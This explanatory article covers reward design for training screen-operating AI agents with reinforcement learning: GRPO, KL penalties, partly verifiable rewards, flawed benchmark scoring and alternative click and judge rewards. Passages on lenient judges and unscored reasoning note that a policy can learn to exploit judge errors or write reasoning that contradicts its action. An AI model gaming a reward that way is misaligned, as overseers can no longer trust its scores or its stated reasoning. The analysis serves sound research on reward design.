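# Reward design for reinforcement learning when task success is only partly verifiable

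## How does reinforcement learning train an agent to use a screen?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces some behaviour, a procedure turns that behaviour into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and they call the scoring procedure the verifier. Scoring errors distort what the policy learns, so the verifier needs to be accurate. For an arithmetic problem, the verifier can compare the answer with a key. Many useful tasks have no complete key, so a program can confirm some ways of succeeding but cannot recognise others.

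Operating a graphical user interface (GUI) is a task of this sort. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a GUI agent as a system that perceives the screen visually and simulates clicks, typing and scrolling, much as a human user would. Older automation scripts relied on fixed coordinates or on the names of elements in a page's code, and broke when the page changed. An agent that works from the screen image can in principle use any software a person can use, including the many old business programs that have no other interface.

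### One task, followed through

An agent might be told to find and open the issue about the broken login page on GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track reported problems, called issues. The agent receives this instruction and a screenshot of the project's front page. It is built around a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. The model writes out its reasoning and then an action in a fixed format, here a click on "Issues" in the side menu. Ordinary software carries out the click, the site loads the list of issues, and the agent receives a new screenshot and a note of its last action. It then clicks the search box, types "login", presses Enter, clicks the matching title, and declares the task finished. The agent takes six actions in total, choosing each from a new screenshot and a slightly longer history.

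The agent could also have used the search bar at the top of the front page or scrolled through the list until the title appeared. Both are valid actions, meaning they correctly advance the task.

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train small agents of this kind, allows 13 types of action, including Click, Write, Scroll and Terminate. Clicks make up about 60% of the steps in its data. A click needs coordinates, so the agent must find the point on the screen that matches a described element, such as "the Issues entry in the side menu". This is a separate skill, called grounding. An agent can be good at choosing the next action and poor at grounding, or the reverse.

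The policy $\pi(a_t \mid \ell, h_t, o_t)$ gives the probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$, given the instruction $\ell$, the history $h_t$ and the current screenshot $o_t$. The policy includes the history because a screenshot shows only part of the computer's state. For example, the screen may not show whether the agent has already submitted a form. The natural reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, so maximising the average reward maximises the chance of success.

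### Learning from recordings first

Training usually begins with imitation. People or programs carry out tasks while software records each screenshot and the action that followed. The recorded action for a given screen and task is the demonstrated action. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model to make the demonstrated output $y$ more probable in its context $x$, by minimising the average of

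$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If the model gives the demonstrated output a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.8 it is 0.22. For this stage Yang and colleagues pooled public recordings from phones and websites and had another language model write out reasoning for each step. They dropped any step whose recorded action a second model reproduced in fewer than three of ten tries. About 81,000 steps from 9,000 recorded attempts remained, only 14.3% of them from the web.

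Imitation works less well on long tasks. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of picking a valid action at each step, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but a mistake can also do more damage than this calculation suggests by taking the agent to a screen that no demonstrator visited, for which it has no example. Hu and colleagues cite the classic result that the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the task, while in the worst case the total penalty for them can grow with its square. They add that interfaces change after the demonstrations are recorded, and that imitation has no way to find a shorter route than the demonstrator's.

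### GRPO, step by step

After imitation, GUI agents are trained with reinforcement learning, usually with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. PPO uses this prediction to measure how much better or worse a result is than expected. GRPO removes the second network and instead compares several outputs for the same input with one another.

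One round goes as follows. The algorithm takes an input, such as the GitLab front page with its instruction, and samples a group of $G$ outputs from the policy as it currently stands. Yang and colleagues use groups of 8; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The verifier gives each output a reward $r_k$. The algorithm then computes each output's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

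$$\hat A_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training should make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per input than PPO because its advantages depend on comparing outputs within a group.

Last comes the update, which maximises this objective:

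$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_k \hat A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_k\Big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_k$ is the probability of output $k$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Every ratio is 1 at the start of the update. The objective increases when $\rho_k$ rises for an output with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage.

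The clip sets a limit on this. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, take an output whose advantage is +1.73. Once its ratio passes 1.2, the second term inside the minimum stays at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 however far the ratio climbs, and the algorithm gains nothing by pushing further. For an output with a negative advantage the floor is a ratio of 0.8. The limit works in one direction only: if an update has moved an output the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the pull back remains at full strength. Clipping restrains each round and no more. The next round starts from the new policy with all ratios back at 1, so many small permitted moves can still carry the policy a long way. (In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments the policy took a single update per batch of samples, in which case the ratio is still 1 when the algorithm computes the gradient and the clip has nothing to do.)

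A model's output is a string of tokens, which are pieces of words or numbers. The original formula in *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio and the clip to each token and averages over the length of the output. Yang and colleagues give the simpler version above, which treats the whole action as one unit.

### What the advantages come to when the reward is yes or no

With rewards of only 0 and 1 the advantages take a simple form. Let $p$ be the group success rate, here the share of the sampled outputs that match the demonstrated action. The average reward is then $p$. A share $p$ of the rewards lies $1-p$ above the average and a share $1-p$ lies $p$ below it, so the variance is

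$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Dividing each distance from the average by the square root of the variance gives the two advantages, which *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) states and proves in this form:

$$A^{+} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^{-} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Suppose that 2 of 8 sampled actions on the GitLab page match the recorded click on "Issues". Then $p = 0.25$, each match receives $\sqrt{3} \approx +1.73$, and each of the six others receives $-\sqrt{1/3} \approx -0.58$. The totals balance, at 3.46 on either side. Other groups of eight look like this:

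| Matches in 8 | Advantage of a match | Advantage of a non-match | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The rarer outcome always gets the stronger push. A single match among seven misses is pushed up as strongly as a single miss among seven matches is pushed down, which is harsh if that miss was another valid action.

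The last column shows how much the policy can learn from a group. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same advantages and shows that the size of the policy's update scales with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the samples succeed. When all of them succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. (The formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Sampling on a screen that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong therefore wastes computation.

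*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that with yes/no rewards, under mild assumptions, repeated rounds of GRPO converge to a higher probability of success than the starting model had. Success here means acceptance by the verifier, so if the verifier accepts only the demonstrated click, the theorem guarantees only that the agent becomes more likely to make that click.

### The KL term

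The remaining piece of the objective is the KL penalty. Its purpose is to keep the policy close to a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed earlier model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

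The divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy is zero when they give every action the same probability, and positive otherwise. In a simplified example, the GitLab front page allows only two actions, clicking "Issues" and clicking the search bar, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If training changes the policy's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. A smaller shift, to 0.6 and 0.4, gives only 0.020. The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies in the first calculation gives 0.511.

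A real policy has too many possible outputs to add up the whole sum, so *DeepSeekMath* estimates it from the samples already drawn. The estimate for each sample is $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference policy's probability for that sample divided by the trained policy's. In the example, a sampled click on "Issues" gives 0.143 and a sampled click on the search bar gives 2.391. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these estimates average to 0.368, the exact value of the sum.

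The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while Yang and colleagues used 0.005 for one model and 0.001 for their others. At 0.001, the penalty for the shift from 0.5 to 0.9 is less than a thousandth of a point, compared with advantages of one or two. Many recent training recipes set $\beta$ to zero, but Yang and colleagues argue that GUI agents need the penalty.

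### Recorded screens and live environments

A GRPO round on the GitLab page can happen in two quite different settings.

In the first, the page comes from a recording. The policy produces eight actions for it, and the verifier compares each with the demonstrated action. None of the actions is carried out, and the next screen also comes from the recording, whatever the policy chose. Training this way needs no phone, browser or server, the reward arrives after every step, and a mistaken click on "delete project" has no effect. Yang and colleagues trained this way on 40,000 recorded steps, after removing some of the opening screens that many recordings share and some of the phone data, which would otherwise have dominated.

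The literature usually calls this offline training, which is slightly misleading because the current policy samples new actions for the recorded screens in every round. However, the policy never sees the consequences of its actions. It also gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the recordings hardly ever contain them. The reward is only partly verifiable because the recording holds one action per screen. An action that matches the recording can be trusted as correct, but one that doesn't match may also be valid.

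In a live environment, the agent acts on a running system, and the reward can depend on whether the issue page is open at the end, however the agent got there. Training then no longer depends on one demonstrator's habits. It does take much more computing and time, because someone has to run many copies of a phone or desktop in parallel, reset them after each attempt and wait for pages to load. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that its agent takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop jobs. At that pace, a single group of eight attempts uses more than five hours of machine time, though the attempts can run in parallel.

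The reward is also sparser. Hu and colleagues describe attempts of 50 to 200 steps with a single yes-or-no reward at the end, so the algorithm has to work out which steps deserve credit. Some actions on real accounts can't be undone, which makes exploration risky. Their survey also covers hybrids of the two settings and attempts to replace the slow live system with a world model, a network that predicts the next screen.

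### How benchmarks keep score

Testing, like training, uses either recorded screens or live environments. On recorded screens, the usual measure is the step score, the share of screens on which the agent reproduces the demonstrated action. In live environments, it is the task success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes.

| Benchmark | What the agent faces | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
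| ScreenSpot-v2 | One screenshot and a description of one element | The predicted point lands on the element |
| AndroidControl | Recorded steps on Android phones | Action type, text and coordinates all match the recording |
| AndroidWorld | Live Android apps | A program finds the device in the required final state |
| WebArena-Lite-v2 | Locally hosted sites: GitLab, a map, a forum, a shop and the shop's administration pages | A script confirms the answer or the final state of the site |
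| Online-Mind2Web | Public websites as they are on the day | A judging model approves the record of the attempt |
| OSWorld | A live desktop computer with ordinary applications | A program confirms the final files or settings |

All of these measures have flaws. Yang and colleagues found errors in the action types or coordinates of roughly 20% of AndroidControl, and built a corrected version with 398 test samples. Results on the live benchmarks depend on step limits, which Yang and colleagues set at 20 for AndroidWorld, 15 for WebArena-Lite-v2 and 30 for Online-Mind2Web. Online-Mind2Web results also depend on the judge. When they scored Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, with two judges, its success rate was 7.3% with one and 19.7% with the other.

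Benchmarks that use programs as judges make mistakes too. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 attempts that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures, and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. The program had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of the 150 attempts, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. The audit looked only at failures, so it doesn't estimate how often benchmarks pass attempts they should fail. According to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5* page, a July 2025 rebuild of OSWorld fixed more than 300 bugs in its 369 tasks.

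### Where the leading agents stand in late 2026

Scores on the original OSWorld are close to the ceiling. In August, the Hangzhou reporter 赵 (2026) reported in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* that a Zhejiang company's agent had taken first place with a 90.2% success rate. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on a new version that checks more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals.

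Agents have more room to improve on longer tasks. On the part of OSWorld 2.0 that runs without internet access, OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), published in July, counted only fully completed tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and found a best result of 20.6% among earlier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The gap between 20.6% and 72.6% therefore reflects both real progress and more generous scoring, and the share due to each can't be determined from these two numbers. Agents are better at grounding, and GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, another test of finding elements on a screen. OpenAI followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements. Newsroom America's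 *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work.

Most published experiments on reward design use much smaller systems, open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues' largest model, with 8 billion, improved from 30.4% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld and from 15.3% to 26.6% on WebArena-Lite-v2 over its full training. A university group can train a model of this size several times and change one ingredient each time, which is necessary to learn what a reward or penalty does. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning, among other things, to build GPT-6 Astra but does not describe the rewards, so it is an open question how far the small-model results apply to agents of that class.

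## What does a partly verifiable reward check?

Yang and colleagues give a formal definition of the reward on recorded screens. Let $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ be the set of valid actions on screen $s$, and let $\tilde a(s)$ be the demonstrated action, which they assume belongs to that set. The reward for a sampled action $a$ is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbf{1}\{a = \tilde a(s)\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is partly verifiable if

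$$\tilde r(s,a)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; a \in \mathcal{A}^*(s), \qquad \text{but} \qquad \tilde r(s,a)=0 \;\not\Rightarrow\; a \notin \mathcal{A}^*(s)$$

On the GitLab front page, a click on "Issues" earns a reward of 1 because it matches the demonstrator's recorded click, which was valid. A click on the search bar and a click that deletes the project both earn 0, because a reward of 0 means only that the action differs from the recording.

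How far a 0 can be trusted depends on the instruction. "Click the Issues entry in the side menu" describes one element, so nearly every click elsewhere is wrong and a 0 is almost as trustworthy as a 1. Yang and colleagues treat grounding tasks like this as close to fully verifiable. "Find and open the issue about the broken login page" can be done in more than one way, so a 0 for the same click is much less informative.

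AndroidControl's recorded steps come with both a specific instruction for the step and the overall goal of the task. Yang and colleagues' largest model reproduces the demonstrated action on 88.9% of test steps when given the specific instruction, but on 64.3% when given only the overall goal. Some of the difference comes from bad planning, and some may come from valid actions that the demonstrator didn't take, but the step score can't separate the two.

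### Sparse, noisy and lenient rewards

Other rewards have different flaws, which need different remedies. A sparse reward, such as the single verdict at the end of a live attempt, tracks the real goal. But *StainFlow* (2026), a study of step rewards for GUI agents, points out that it gives no credit to the useful steps of a failed attempt and doesn't penalise detours in a successful one. The reward on recorded screens, by contrast, arrives after every action but can be wrong about whether that action helps.

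"Sparse" has a second meaning in this literature. *GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any reward that scores a click only as a hit or a miss, because a click one pixel outside the target earns the same zero as a click on the far side of the screen.

A policy can learn more easily from a randomly noisy reward than from a partly verifiable one. Suppose a verifier gives the wrong result at random in 10% of cases, whatever the action. A valid action then gets an average reward of 0.9 and an invalid one gets 0.1, so with enough samples the policy can still learn which is better. A partly verifiable reward repeats the same error on every sample. The click on the search bar always gets 0, just as a harmful click does, so more sampling doesn't help the policy distinguish them.

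A lenient judge makes the opposite error of accepting failures. WebArena-Lite-v2 uses a language model to decide whether some free-text answers are close enough to the expected ones. Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in this role after GPT-4o produced false positives. If such a judge supplies the training reward, the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Comparison with a recording gives the policy less to exploit, since the surest way to score well is to copy the demonstrator.

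A judge can also wrongly give or withhold credit. *StainFlow* tests GUI-Critic-R1, a model that grades each step from local context such as the current screenshot and action. The model can make either error when the evidence lies further back in the attempt. Unlike a comparison with a recording, this kind of critic can credit a valid alternative, but its positive verdicts are less reliable.

### From the definition to a number

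Exact equality is too strict for real clicks, because two clicks on the same button rarely land on the same pixel. Yang and colleagues therefore allow some tolerance, and they add a small reward for well-formed output:

$$\tilde r = 0.1\, r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.9\, r_{\text{acc}}, \qquad r_{\text{acc}} = r_{\text{act}} \cdot r_{\text{val}} \cdot r_{\text{g}}$$

The format term $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the output has its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags and the answer parses as JSON, a text format with named fields. The accuracy term multiplies three factors:

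- $r_{\text{act}}$ is 1 if the action type, such as Click or Write, matches the recording.
- $r_{\text{val}}$ is 1 if the text value is similar enough to the recorded text.
- $r_{\text{g}}$ is 1 if the predicted point falls inside the box around the recorded element.

*PRO-CUA* (2026), which rebuilds this reward as a baseline, sets the grounding factor to 1 for actions that have no coordinates, so the factor has no effect on their reward.

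Suppose the GitLab page also has a second link to the list of issues, in its header. Four outputs for this page would score as follows:

| Output | Format | Action type | Inside the box | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on "Issues" in the side menu, as recorded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Click on the second link to the same list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Click on "Merge requests", which is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
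| Output that the program can't parse | 0 | – | – | 0 |

If these four outputs form one GRPO group, their advantages are +1.72, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.74. The update therefore penalizes the second link as much as the wrong click.

The format term can have a large effect on the update despite its small weight of 0.1. It has no effect when every output in a group is well formed, because GRPO's normalisation turns rewards of 0.1 and 1.0 into the same advantages as 0 and 1. But if no output in a group of eight matches the recording and one is malformed, seven outputs earn 0.1 and one earns 0. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the malformed output an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The update therefore reinforces seven unmatched clicks, some of them perhaps harmful, because they are well formed.

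Because the accuracy factors are multiplied, a long press on the right menu entry earns 0.1 for having the wrong action type, the same as a click on the wrong entry. A weighted sum would give the long press partial credit. Multiplying makes sense if the parts of an action are useless separately, but it also penalizes a small departure from the recording as much as a large one.

The reward does not check the reasoning or the short description of the action that the policy writes. The policy could write reasoning that supports opening the merge requests, then click on "Issues" and still earn 1.0. The software adds the description to the history that the agent receives at the next step, so in live use a false description could mislead the agent about what it has already done.

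The reward also needs a recorded action to compare with. *PRO-CUA* points out that the reward can't score screens from failed attempts, where no verified reference action exists. An agent that has opened the wrong menu therefore gets no feedback from this reward when it most needs it.

### When a match is wrong

Under the first half of the definition, a positive reward can be trusted. In practice, this depends on the tolerances and the recordings, and both let some errors through.

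The text check uses word-level F1, a measure of how many words two texts share. Precision is the share of the typed words that appear in the recorded text, recall is the share of the recorded words that the agent typed, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The typed text passes if its F1 score against the recorded text is above 0.5. Suppose the recorded text is "delete draft 3" and the agent types "delete draft 2". Two of the three words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. The action earns the full reward, although the agent has named the wrong draft. Typing "Transfer 500 to Anna" when the recorded text is "Transfer 50 to Anna" also passes, with an F1 of 0.75.

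The check also rejects searches that might work. Against the recorded search "login", the phrase "broken login page" has a precision of one third and a recall of 1. Its F1 is exactly 0.5, so it fails, though it might work just as well. "Log in" scores 0 because it shares no word with "login". A stricter threshold would catch the wrong draft but reject more harmless rewordings. No single threshold prevents both mistakes, because F1 gives the decisive word the same weight as every other word.

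Yang and colleagues use a stricter rule for one of their tests, which runs on their version of Multimodal-Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded web tasks. The action type and text must match exactly, so "Delete draft 2" would earn full marks in training but count as an error in this test.

Errors in the recordings are probably more damaging. AndroidControl is one of the main sources of Yang and colleagues' training data. To clean a test set drawn from it, they used Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, to compare each recorded action with the instruction for that step. The model rejected 102 of 500 samples, which suggests an error rate of about 20%, though some of those rejections may be mistakes.

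*AndroidControl-Curated* (2025), another attempt to clean up this benchmark, gives examples of three kinds of fault: unclear tasks, steps with several valid actions, and labels that contradict what is on the screen. Only the wrong labels make the positive rewards unreliable. Steps with several valid actions produce false negatives even when the recording is correct.

Android in the Wild (AITW), another of the sources, has similar problems. *AMEX* (2024), which introduced a different set of phone recordings, describes several types of error in AITW's test set. It also reports a check by hired annotators, who sometimes accepted both the recorded action and an action on another element.

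When a label is wrong, the invalid recorded action earns 1.0 and every valid action earns 0.1. A plausible wrong label, such as a click on a neighbouring menu entry, is more harmful than an absurd one because the policy is more likely to produce it. If none of eight samples match the wrong label, all the well-formed outputs earn 0.1, and the policy learns nothing about which action to choose. If one sample matches, it gets an advantage of +2.65.

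### What filtering can and cannot repair

Even before filtering, the labels mix human and machine work. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the recorded action as a reference and had it write the reasoning, the action type, any text value and a description of the target element. It could choose a different action if there was a good reason to, but the coordinates still came from the original recording. As a result, a label can, for example, describe the search bar but give coordinates in the side menu.

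Two filters remove many of these cases. One is the test described earlier, which requires at least three of ten predictions by Qwen3-VL-8B to match the recorded action in type and, for clicks, to have nearby coordinates. In the other, Qwen3-VL-32B uses the screenshot and a description of the target to draw a box around the element, and the step stays only if the recorded point lies inside the box. These boxes then serve as the targets for $r_{\text{g}}$ in reinforcement learning, so a box that is too large lets clicks on neighbouring elements pass.

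Together, the filters removed about half of the original 170,000 steps. For a 3-billion-parameter model, training on the filtered data in the imitation stage raised the step score on AndroidControl's high-level tasks by 4.5 points and Pass@4, which counts a screen as solved if any of four attempts matches, by 6.3 points. The separate filtering before reinforcement learning added 0.5 and 3.7 points, respectively, but its purpose was to balance the data across platforms and task stages. Neither comparison measures how many wrong labels remain. The model that drew the boxes also cleaned the AndroidControl test set, so errors it tends to overlook could remain in both the training data and the test set.

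The first filter measures agreement rather than correctness, so a wrong label passes easily if Qwen3-VL-8B tends to make the same mistake as the recording. These plausible wrong labels also do the most harm in GRPO, particularly since Yang and colleagues start their largest agent from Qwen3-VL-8B.

The filter also discards good data. Suppose the recorded action is valid but unusual, and the model chooses it one time in five. If the ten predictions are independent, the chance of at least three matches is only 32%, so the filter will probably drop the step. If the model chooses the recorded action half the time, the chance is 95%. The filter is therefore more likely to keep screens where the demonstrator did what the model would have done. This removes some of the ambiguous steps, but also some difficult steps that might have taught the policy something new.

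The box check tests only whether the coordinates match the description of the element, not whether using that element advances the task. If the demonstrator clicked on "Merge requests" by mistake and GPT-4.1 described the target as the "Merge requests" entry, the step still passes because the click matches the description.

Neither filter adds a second correct answer. If the model predicts the side menu half the time and the search bar the other half, the GitLab step will very likely pass both filters with the side menu as its only label. Reinforcement learning will then penalise the model for choosing the search bar.

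### Rewarding a near miss

Other teams have changed how the reward measures a match. Tang and colleagues work on grounding, where the policy draws a box around the described element and the centre of the box serves as the click. They replace the yes-or-no check with a score that falls smoothly with distance from the centre of the target. They justify the shape with data on human users, whose clicks cluster around the centres of elements. For a predicted centre $(x, y)$ and a target with centre $(x^*, y^*)$, width $w$ and height $h$, the point reward is

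$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-x^*)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y-y^*)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma_x = 0.5\,w, \quad \sigma_y = 0.5\,h$$

The first term is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve that is wider for larger elements. The second term, the coverage reward, turns the predicted and true boxes into Gaussian distributions and measures how much they overlap. It is 1 when the boxes are identical and 0.8 when the predicted box has the right centre but twice the width and height. The total reward is the sum of the two terms, so its maximum is 2.

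*Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, uses a different curve for clicks:

$$r_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-(\hat\delta_x^4 + \hat\delta_y^4)\right)$$

Here $\hat\delta_x$ and $\hat\delta_y$ are the horizontal and vertical errors, each divided by a fixed tolerance in pixels. The fourth power keeps the reward high near the centre and makes it drop steeply beyond the tolerance. For a button 100 pixels wide and an illustrative tolerance of 50 pixels, the point rewards for a purely horizontal error are:

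| Distance from centre (pixels) | Hit or miss | Gaussian | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 45 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

If all eight attempts in a group are near misses, the hit-or-miss reward scores them the same, so the policy learns nothing from them. The Gaussian reward gives the closest attempt a positive advantage, so the policy can improve before it first hits the target.

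Tang and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. On ScreenSpot-v2, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.3% after training with the Gaussian rewards and 87.4% after training with the best hit-or-miss reward. When they used the Gaussian only inside the target box and gave zero outside it, the model scored 88.4%, so most of the benefit came from grading the misses. Scaling the curve to the element also matters, since a fixed width for all elements gave 87.8%. However, they list a score of 88.8% for the base model before this training, which is higher than the hit-or-miss result. The Gaussian rewards therefore improved the score by 4.5 points over the base model and 5.9 points over the hit-or-miss version.

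A smoother curve doesn't help the reward identify valid alternatives. This hardly matters for grounding, because the instruction names the element. But if someone applied the same reward to the whole GitLab task, it could rank a wrong action above a valid one. Suppose two menu entries of equal size sit one directly below the other. Their centres are one entry height apart, so a box drawn perfectly around the wrong entry earns a point reward of 0.14 and a coverage reward of 0.61, for a total of 0.74, or 37% of the maximum. The second link in the page header leads to the right place but earns almost nothing, because it is far from the recorded click.

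### Adding a language model to the check

*Step-GUI Technical Report* combines its click reward with several others. The action type must match the reference exactly. For swipes, the reward depends on how closely the direction matches. For typed text, a language model compares the content with the reference and gives a score between 0 and 1. Such a model could in principle treat "log in" and "login" as equivalent and draft 2 and draft 3 as different, which word counting can't do. Any mistakes in the model's scores become mistakes in the reward.

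Another language model judges the output for consistency with the user's intent, fluency and quality of reasoning. This scores the reasoning that Yang and colleagues leave unscored, but fluent reasoning can accompany a bad click. The click reward still measures distance from one reference point, and its tolerance is fixed whatever the size of the element. A tolerance of 50 pixels might cover several icons in a toolbar but only the middle of a large banner. Yang and colleagues criticise fixed distance thresholds in benchmarks for this reason.

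StepFun's own test data is more flexible than this click reward. Its AndroidDaily benchmark contains 3,146 recorded steps, and annotators could mark several regions of a screen as valid targets for one click. Such labels would let a training reward accept both links on the GitLab page, but someone would first have to find and mark the alternatives.

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a phone agent from Xiaomi, arranges its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. Its authors chose this over a weighted sum because scores for different qualities are hard to put on a common scale. The checks run as follows:

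1. A parser rejects output that the software can't read or execute, with a reward of −1.0.
2. A rule compares the action and its parameters with the recorded ones. A mismatch earns −0.5.
3. Another rule checks that the required parts of the reasoning are present and in order. A failure earns −0.5.
4. A language model checks whether the reasoning conflicts with the screen, the history or the goal. A failure earns −0.5.
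5. A language model checks whether the reasoning, the description and the action agree with one another. A failure earns −0.5, and an output that passes everything earns 1.0.

This order saves money because the expensive judges run only on outputs that have passed the cheap checks. It also closes a gap in Yang and colleagues' reward, because an output whose reasoning supports the merge requests but whose action is a click on "Issues" should fail the last check.

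Checking for a match first, though, works against valid alternatives. The second link on the GitLab page doesn't match the recording, and the procedure stops before a language model evaluates it. Because the judges can only take reward away from actions that match, a valid action that doesn't match can't earn it. If every output in a group is readable, the rewards are −0.5 and 1.0, which produce the same advantages as 0 and 1. Training then discourages the valid click as strongly as it would under the simplest matching rule.

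Xiaomi's data may reduce this problem. For common requests, annotators recorded several equivalent routes through an app, starting from different entry points. If the training set includes one recording that uses the side menu and another that uses the search bar, each click receives a positive reward on one copy of the screen and a negative reward on the other. Training can then reinforce both routes, although each comparison still accepts only one.

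## How do these rewards differ from those in mathematics?

In mathematics, the reward usually doesn't depend on how the model reaches the answer. A model can solve an equation by factoring or with the quadratic formula, and a program that compares final answers rewards either method if the answer is correct. The reward on recorded screens is closer to comparing each line of a student's working with the textbook's solution.

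### How a program checks an answer or a proof

An answer checker first extracts the final answer, which the model has usually been told to put inside a marked box. It then normalises the answer's spacing and formatting. Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to a reference answer by comparing the text, comparing numbers within a tolerance, or using computer algebra. If the reference is 1/2 and the model writes 0.50, the text comparison fails but the numerical one succeeds.

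Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, allows a stricter check. The model writes a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel verifies every inference. The kernel accepts any valid proof of the statement, so the reward doesn't depend on which approach the model takes.

However, someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel can't check the translation. If the translated assumptions contradict one another, for example, any conclusion follows and a trivial proof passes. Lean also defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right can mean something else. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks of five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them. These counts aren't error rates, because the variants share problems.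 Some faults make a problem too easy and others make it unprovable, so they can raise or lower scores. A bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, also let at least three unproved results from one AI prover pass.

### Where interface control differs

A mathematics problem typically has one final answer that people can write in many ways, while a screen often has several valid actions that lead to different places. This makes false negatives easier to repair in mathematics, where a better rule can establish that 0.50 equals 1/2. A rule can't determine from the screenshot and the recorded click whether GitLab's search bar leads to the right issue, because that depends on how the site behaves.

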